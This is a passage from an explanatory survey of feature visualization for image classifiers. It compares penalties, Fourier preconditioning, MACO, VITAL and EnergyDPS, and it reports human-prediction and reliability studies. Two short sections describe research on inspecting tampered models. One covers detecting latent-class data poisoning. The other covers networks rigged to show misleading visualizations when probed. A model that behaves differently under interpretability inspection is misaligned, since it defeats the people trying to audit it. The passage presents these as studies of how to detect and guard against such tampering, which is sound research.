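They also ran an inversion test on 1,000 photographs, reconstructing each from one network's activations and classifying the result with a second network. For reconstructions from VGG19, the second network was right 44.0% of the time with a total variation penalty and 43.5% with a Sobolev-filtered gradient. For reconstructions from DenseNet121, a deeper network, the figures were 5.9% and 4.5%. Filtering both the gradient and the image lowered accuracy to 13.8% for VGG19 but raised it to 10.4% for DenseNet121. Accuracy differed less between the penalty and the filtered gradient than between the two inverted networks.

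### A different optimum or a slower path

In principle, a penalty changes which image is best, but an invertible rescaling does not. Suppose the activation depends on the strength $h$ of some fine pattern as $4h - h^2$, which peaks at $h = 2$. Subtracting a penalty of $h^2$ moves the peak to $h = 1$. If we instead write $h = wz$, with any nonzero weight $w$, and optimize $z$, the peak is at $z = 2/w$, where the image still has $h = 2$.

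However, the path changes a lot. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at $h = 0$, plain ascent gets halfway to the peak in about three steps, but with $w = 1/32$ it takes about 3,500. Stopping after 2,560 steps would cover only about 39% of the distance, so stopping early can look like a penalty on fine detail.

A real network's activation also has many local peaks. Suppose one is at an image with a broad shape and another is at a grainy image. If the gradient initially points mostly towards grain, an ordinary search climbs towards the grainy peak. A search that changes high frequencies much more slowly may reach the broad shape's peak first and stay there. Both peaks exist under either parameterization, but the parameterization affects which starting images lead to each peak.

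In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up gradient ascent or leads it to different optima. Ordinary gradient ascent seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is merely slower. But preconditioning still seems to reduce high-frequency patterns when all other regularizers are turned off, which suggests different optima. This second observation does not rule out a difference in speed alone, because a search that stops before the high frequencies have grown would give the same result. Olah and colleagues also warn that fair comparisons are hard, since each method needs its own settings.

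Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned several of these techniques separately on Stable Diffusion, judging the images by eye. Dividing each frequency component of the gradient by its frequency gave better or equally good images in nearly every comparison. A mild total variation penalty and gradient blurring helped when they visualized raw channels. Neither helped with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as more specific features, and they turned both off for those features.

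### Inspecting a suspect classifier

*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) uses Fourier weights to examine classifiers that someone may have tampered with. In a latent-class attack, the training data include images of an undeclared class under a known class's label, such as aeroplanes labelled as cats. The defender has only the trained classifier and 30 clean images of each known class.

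Their detector searches for an input that the classifier confidently assigns to a known class but whose internal features don't resemble those of any known class. On small CIFAR-10 photographs, its score for telling attacked models from clean ones was 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. To see the hidden class without the usual grain, they keep the same objective but optimize Fourier coefficients weighted by $1/f^{\alpha}$. In a 32-pixel-wide image, the lowest frequency gets 16 times the weight of the highest frequency along a row when $\alpha = 1$, and 256 times when $\alpha = 2$.

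The resulting images often contained cross shapes when the hidden class was aeroplanes and triangular sails when it was ships. Yang and colleagues knew the hidden class when they judged whether the images resembled it, but a real investigator would not know it.

### Pixels against Fourier coefficients on newer networks

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) provide a rare numerical comparison in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They visualized 500 ImageNet classes for each of three networks, the vision transformers FlexiViT and ViT and the convolutional network ResNetV2. They made one set of images by optimizing pixels and another by optimizing rescaled Fourier coefficients, with the same ten random transformations in both cases. They made a third set with their own method, MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization).

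The plausibility score measures how far each image lies from real photographs of its class, according to the network's intermediate layers. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the whole set of visualizations with real photographs. Lower is better for both:

| Score and method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| Plausibility, Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
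| Plausibility, MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| FID, pixels | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |
| FID, Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| FID, MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |

The Fourier parameterization outperformed pixels in five of the six comparisons, by 3% to 8%. Pixels did about 1% better on FlexiViT's FID, a difference too small to mean much. With strong random transformations, the Fourier parameterization seems to add little on these measures, at least for these networks.

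Fel and colleagues also averaged the spectra of ten Fourier-parameterized visualizations for each of ViT's 1,000 classes and found much more high-frequency energy than in the average spectrum of ImageNet photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and they suggest that the weights stop working in very deep models, where high frequencies eventually come through. This is a risk with any rescaling that only slows the buildup of high frequencies.

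### Fixing the magnitudes

MACO removes the network's control over how strong each frequency is. It describes each wave by its magnitude $r$ and phase $\varphi$, fixes $r$ at the average for ImageNet photographs, and optimizes only $\varphi$:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})$$

In the four-pixel row 9, 5, 3, 3, the wave with one cycle has a magnitude of about 3.2. MACO could shift this wave along the row but could not change its magnitude. Fel and colleagues chose to optimize phase because people rely on it more than on magnitude to recognize objects. The method needs no penalty weight and only two random transformations: added noise and a crop that keeps about a quarter of the image on average.

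MACO had the best score in every column of the table, though its lead over the Fourier method in FID on ResNetV2 was under 2%. The table's two measures somewhat favour MACO, because both reward resemblance to ImageNet photographs and MACO takes its magnitudes from them. In a third, less circular test, Fel and colleagues ran the images through six other classifiers to see how often these recognized the intended class. For images made from ResNetV2, the six were right 82% to 97% of the time with MACO and 20% to 64% with the Fourier method. MACO also did better in all twelve comparisons on the two transformers, by smaller margins. The constraint may not account for all of MACO's advantage, since the two methods used different random transformations, and an ablation on FlexiViT confirms that the crop matters a good deal.

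Fixing the spectrum can also be too restrictive. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever excites a chosen feature, with MACO's magnitudes fixed to the photograph's. On InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), optimizing pixels tended to produce adversarial noise, which MACO and Fourier parameterization both controlled better. MACO's images were slightly noisier and lower in contrast than the Fourier ones, so the researchers chose Fourier parameterization for this network, though they considered MACO suitable for deeper ones.

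| Approach | What it changes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties and image blurring | The objective, by favouring smooth images | They weaken real edges and textures along with grain |
| Random transformations | The objective, by averaging the activation over many versions of the image | Meaningless patterns survive if they excite the network in every version, while features that need an exact position, size or angle lose out |
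| Preconditioning | The speed of each frequency, and so the path and the local optimum | High frequencies still build up if the gradient keeps pushing for them |
| MACO | The set of possible images, by fixing every magnitude | It cannot show a feature that needs an unusual mix of frequencies |

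## What cleaner images gain and lose in faithfulness

A visualization can be faithful to a network by showing whatever excites a unit most among all possible images, even if that is noise, or by showing what excites the unit in photographs. Removing high frequencies can make an image less faithful in the first sense and more faithful in the second.

### Any possible image, or natural images

Suppose a unit's activation is $s + 3g$, where $s$ is the strength of a broad shape in the image and $g$ is the strength of a fine pattern. If total contrast is limited so that $s^2 + g^2 = 1$, the activation is highest, at about 3.2, when $s \approx 0.32$ and $g \approx 0.95$. The resulting image is nearly all fine pattern, and it correctly shows what excites the unit most.

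Now suppose that $g$ never exceeds 0.05 in photographs. The fine pattern then adds at most 0.15 to the activation on a photograph, while the shape can add up to 1. A penalty that removes the pattern cuts the activation from 3.2 to 1, but the remaining image shows what drives the unit on photographs.

This works only because the pattern is faint in photographs. If the pattern were fur, with a strength of up to 0.5, it could add as much as 1.5 to the activation. Removing it would hide the main thing the unit detects and make the image unfaithful in both senses.

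Mahendran and Vedaldi argue for focusing on natural images because people use these networks on such images and have comparatively little reason to study how the networks behave on others. Training also leaves that behaviour largely unspecified.

The argument for allowing any possible image in a visualization is that networks also receive inputs that don't look like photographs, including ones an attacker has designed. Fel and colleagues add that a visualization may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, one that the network relies on although it has no real connection to the class. *Feature Visualization* describes the same tradeoff, in which stronger regularization makes images more relevant to real use but more likely to reflect misleading correlations.

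An image can also show the right kind of feature at an unnatural strength. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, visualized seven brain regions in a model that predicts brain activity. From V1 to V4 in the visual cortex, the patterns became larger and more complex, which matches what neuroscientists know about these areas. But the images for a face-selective region produced a predicted response about four times as high as a photograph of a face did.

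### Less grain from robust networks

Adversarially robust networks suggest that grain does not come only from the search method, so removing it may make images less faithful. These networks are trained on adversarial examples so that they resist small changes to their inputs. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), optimizing images for robust networks produced easily recognizable features without any regularizer, while the same procedure often failed on standard networks.

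*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports the same contrast. Features of a standard network looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks had distinct patterns, even when training built each altered input in one step instead of seven to save computation. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) shows that the difference is already visible in the gradients, which follow visible features such as edges in adversarially trained networks but look like noise in standard ones.

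The effect doesn't seem specific to adversarial training. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review, notes that networks made robust by other methods show it too, but cautions that the evidence consists mostly of visualizations, which people judge by eye.

These comparisons change the network's training but not the search, so the grain must partly reflect what a standard network has learned. Robust convolutional networks also use pooling and striding, so those operations can't fully explain the grain. Plausibly, the architecture introduces high frequencies into the gradient, and training determines how strongly the network responds to them. If so, a penalty that cleans up a standard network's image also hides that network's real sensitivity to high frequencies. A robust network's cleaner image can't replace the standard network's image, because it shows what a different network has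 learned.

### The cost of smoothing at each layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi measured this loss of faithfulness in 2014 through inversion, the search for an image that reproduces a photograph's activations at one layer. They calculated the error as the distance between the two images' activations, divided by the average distance between the activations of different photographs. An error of 10% means that the two images' activations are a tenth as far apart as those of different photographs typically are.

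They used an AlexNet-type network, an early ImageNet classifier, and averaged over 100 photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the inversion with three weights on the total variation penalty:

| Layer | Weight 0.5 | Weight 5 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 (first convolution) | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| conv3 (third convolution) | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| pool5 (last pooling layer) | 16.6% | 15.5% | 19.0% |
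| fc8 (class scores) | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

The heaviest penalty quadrupled the error at the first layer but added only about three percentage points at the last. Early layers encode fine detail, so smoothing removes much of what they respond to, while the class scores depend less on that detail. This suggests that a strong penalty is riskier when visualizing an early channel than a class, although these errors come from inversion, which is a different task from activation maximization.

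With a much weaker penalty, inversions from the deepest layers had very low error but barely resembled natural images. The network therefore responds in nearly the same way to many strange images as it does to a photograph. For the deepest layers, Mahendran and Vedaldi chose a penalty weight of 50 despite its higher error, because it gave more readable pictures.

A 2016 experiment tested whether the remaining error in reconstructed images changed the network's classification. With a suitable penalty strength for each layer, the network usually gave at least 80% of the reconstructions the same class as the original photographs.

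They also asked 13 people unfamiliar with this line of research to compare inversions of 25 photographs from four layers. Each person saw two versions made with different regularization strengths (none, weak or strong) and picked the one "whose content is more easily understood". People preferred at least some regularization at every layer, and strong regularization for very deep layers. The study measured readability, and a readable image can still misrepresent what the network uses.

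### Higher activation against closer resemblance

Fel and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they removed parts of their own method, MACO, and of the Fourier method on the vision transformer FlexiViT. The logit is the network's raw score for the intended class, and a lower FID means a closer resemblance to real photographs:

| Method | Logit | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier, with random transformations | 3.22 | 259.0 |
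| Fourier, without them | 12.4 | 312.5 |
| MACO, with random crops and noise | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| MACO, without crops | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| MACO, without crops or noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |

Removing the transformations from the Fourier method nearly quadrupled the logit but made the images less like photographs. The images with the higher logit are more faithful if all possible images count, because they come closer to what excites the class output most. It is harder to say whether the images made with transformations are more faithful if only natural images count, because FID measures how closely images resemble natural ones, not whether they show the right features.

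The last row shows MACO without crops or noise. It still fixes every Fourier magnitude at its average in natural images, but its FID is slightly worse than that of the Fourier method without transformations, so a natural balance of frequencies is not enough to make an image look natural.

Constraining an image's frequencies does not ensure that the image contains what drove a decision. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to visualize the six neurons that contributed most to a classifier's prediction, then gave the resulting image back to the classifier. A ResNet-50 made the same prediction for 92% of these images, but a vision transformer did so for only 11%. When they visualized six features from a sparse autoencoder instead, the transformer's rate rose to 99%, while the ResNet's fell to 83%. The constraint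 on the image was the same each time, so the choice of what to visualize mattered a great deal.

### Can people predict the network's responses?

A more direct test of faithfulness on natural images is whether a visualization helps people predict how the network will respond to a photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran this test on channels of Inception V1 (GoogLeNet) in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants studied reference images for a channel, then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate it. The references were either visualizations made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues or photographs from ImageNet.

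In the main experiment, with 10 participants, people chose correctly 82% of the time with the synthetic images and 92% with the photographs. They were also more confident with the photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no references scored close to that. Another experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. With a single reference image, accuracy was 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

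The synthetic images conveyed something true about the network's behaviour on photographs, but less than real photographs did. Borowski and colleagues chose the new photographs from the extremes of each channel's activations to make the task as easy as possible, so accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary pairs. The reference photographs also came from the same collection as the new ones, so people could sometimes answer correctly by matching whole scenes, without knowing which part activated the channel.

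Fel and colleagues used a task that prevents scene matching. Participants compared two copies of the same photograph, each with a different square hidden, and judged which would produce the stronger response from the network. The 174 participants, recruited online, saw images from the 2017 method, MACO images with or without a mask that fades unimportant areas, or no visualization at all. The study covered class outputs of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

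People who saw MACO images predicted significantly better than those who saw images from the 2017 method. The 2017 method did not differ significantly from no visualization, but this doesn't prove that the 2017 method's images are useless. The result is compatible with Borowski and colleagues' 82%, because telling two versions of one photograph apart is harder than choosing between photographs from opposite extremes, and the networks and targets were different.

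MACO's images were both more realistic and more useful in this study, but Fel and colleagues warn that generating realistic images "does not necessarily imply effective explanation of the neural networks".

### Reliability tests

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a visualization has to reflect how a unit behaves on photographs. They first built networks that produce misleading visualizations. In Inception V1, they added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from images under optimization with 99.49% accuracy. Its output switches a unit from responding to feathers in photographs to responding to doughnuts during feature visualization, so the finished image shows doughnuts, which do not activate the unit in photographs. Altering the whole final layer this way lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

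Another version of this trick needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added filters that are inactive at natural activation levels and dominate above them. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had almost identical visualizations, with no change in the network's accuracy. Smoothing would defeat this trick only if it also kept the unit's activation within its natural range.

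Few people will encounter a network that has been deliberately manipulated like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception V1. They fed it visualizations of its classes, made with the 2017 method, and compared the activations at every layer with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations' scores stayed around 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

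These images were already fairly clean, because the 2017 method combines Fourier parameterization with random transformations. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization could differ from photographs in its low-level features, but the mismatch extended well into the middle of the network, which is a bigger problem. They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, a broad claim to base on the class outputs of one network.

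Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can learn from a function's extremes. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the functions $x$ and $x^{10}$ both have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. Perfect visualizations of these extremes would therefore be the same for both functions, yet at $x = 0.8$ one equals 0.8 and the other about 0.11. Their proof shows that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two extremes guarantees a more accurate prediction of the output than guessing the midpoint.

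This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but visualizations can still be informative about a particular network, as they were for Borowski and colleagues' participants. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them, and always with other evidence such as dataset examples.

### What a learned prior adds

One response to these problems is to use a learned prior to keep the search among realistic images. A common choice is a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search adjusts the numbers instead of the pixels, so it can reach only pictures the generator can make.

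Suppose a unit responds only to beaks, but the generator has learned to draw whole birds. The result will show a beak, a bird and perhaps a branch, and a viewer can't tell which of them activated the unit. *Feature Visualization* raises this objection. Dataset photographs have the same ambiguity, which was a reason for optimizing images instead. Fel and colleagues left generator-based methods out of their benchmark because a learned prior would inevitably improve the realism scores.

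Total variation is also a prior, though a much simpler one than a generator, and the resulting image reflects both the feature and the penalty's bias toward smoothness. That bias is easy to describe and account for, while a generator can add an entire plausible object to the image.

### Matching the features of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) draws on real images without a separate generator. It makes the generated image's features resemble those that photographs produce in the network under study, rather than maximizing an activation. For each channel in a few chosen layers, it sorts the activations from the generated image and those from the reference photographs, then reduces the difference between values of equal rank. If the generated image gives 9, 1 and 4 and the photographs give 2, 7 and 3, the optimization moves 1 towards 2, 4 towards 3 and 9 towards 7.

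The method matches the generated image's activations to those of reference images. This discourages patterns that repeat across the image, because they produce more high activations than a real photograph would. The references for a class are random photographs of that class, and those for a hidden neuron are the image crops that activate it most. To keep out features that merely accompany the target, such as grass behind an animal, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by its estimated relevance to that neuron. They also keep a total variation penalty to remove remaining noise.

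They compared class visualizations on several networks, including these two:

| Network and method | Target network recognizes the class | CLIP recognizes the class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422.4 |
| ResNet50, MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 360.7 |
| ResNet50, VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 58.8 |
| ViT-L-32, Fourier | 17.0% | 10.3% | 1983.1 |
| ViT-L-32, MACO | 24.9% | 17.5% | 2318.9 |
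| ViT-L-32, VITAL | 89.6% | 56.0% | 147.3 |

CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text. On the real photographs used for comparison with ResNet50, it scored 69.1%, only slightly above VITAL. (These FID scores rely on a different network's features from those in Fel and colleagues' work, so the two sets are not comparable.)

Most of this evidence concerns realism. FID measures how closely the images' features match those of photographs, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to what VITAL optimizes. CLIP's score shows that the class is recognizable. The target network's accuracy on the images is more relevant to faithfulness, but the network would usually classify an ordinary photograph of the class correctly too, and that would not show which of the photograph's features mattered.

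In one study, 58 participants rated how well images fitted a class name and how well images for a hidden neuron fitted the crops that excite it, and described images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The ratings for hidden neurons again favour images that resemble the crops, and VITAL builds its images from such crops. VITAL also came first in a multiple-choice study that Görgün and colleagues modelled partly on Fel and colleagues' protocol. This study may be closer to a test of prediction, although Görgün and colleagues describe it as similar to the comparison with crops.

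### A 2026 comparison at equal activation

A clearer image may simply excite the network less, which makes methods hard to compare. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this by comparing methods at similar activation levels. Their own method, EnergyDPS, draws images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

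where $p(x)$ is how likely an image is among natural images, $s(x)$ is the activation of the chosen feature, and $\beta$ sets how much the activation counts. At $\beta = 0$ the method produces ordinary natural images. At $\beta = 1$, an image whose activation is higher by 2 becomes about 7.4 times as likely, relative to the others, as it was before.

The logarithm of this expression is $\log p(x) + \beta s(x)$, plus a constant. This has the same form as an activation minus a penalty, but the penalty now depends on how rare the image is in nature. Zhou and colleagues approximate $p$ with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. They also draw varied samples instead of searching for the single highest-scoring image, which may be very atypical.

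One comparison of MACO and EnergyDPS used 100 features of the vision model DINOv3. The average activation was 16.5 for MACO and 16.2 for EnergyDPS. Four people and two AI models, who did not know which method had produced which images, rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The human average was 1.92 for MACO and 2.92 for EnergyDPS, and both AI models also preferred EnergyDPS. The raters' descriptions also agreed somewhat more closely for the EnergyDPS images.

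The activations were similar, so the images became clearer without a much weaker response. But the diffusion model fills in whatever the feature leaves open, so raters could agree on a concept that came from the diffusion model. The raters also did not have to predict how DINOv3 would respond to new photographs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible-looking pictures and miss unnatural-looking evidence that the model uses.
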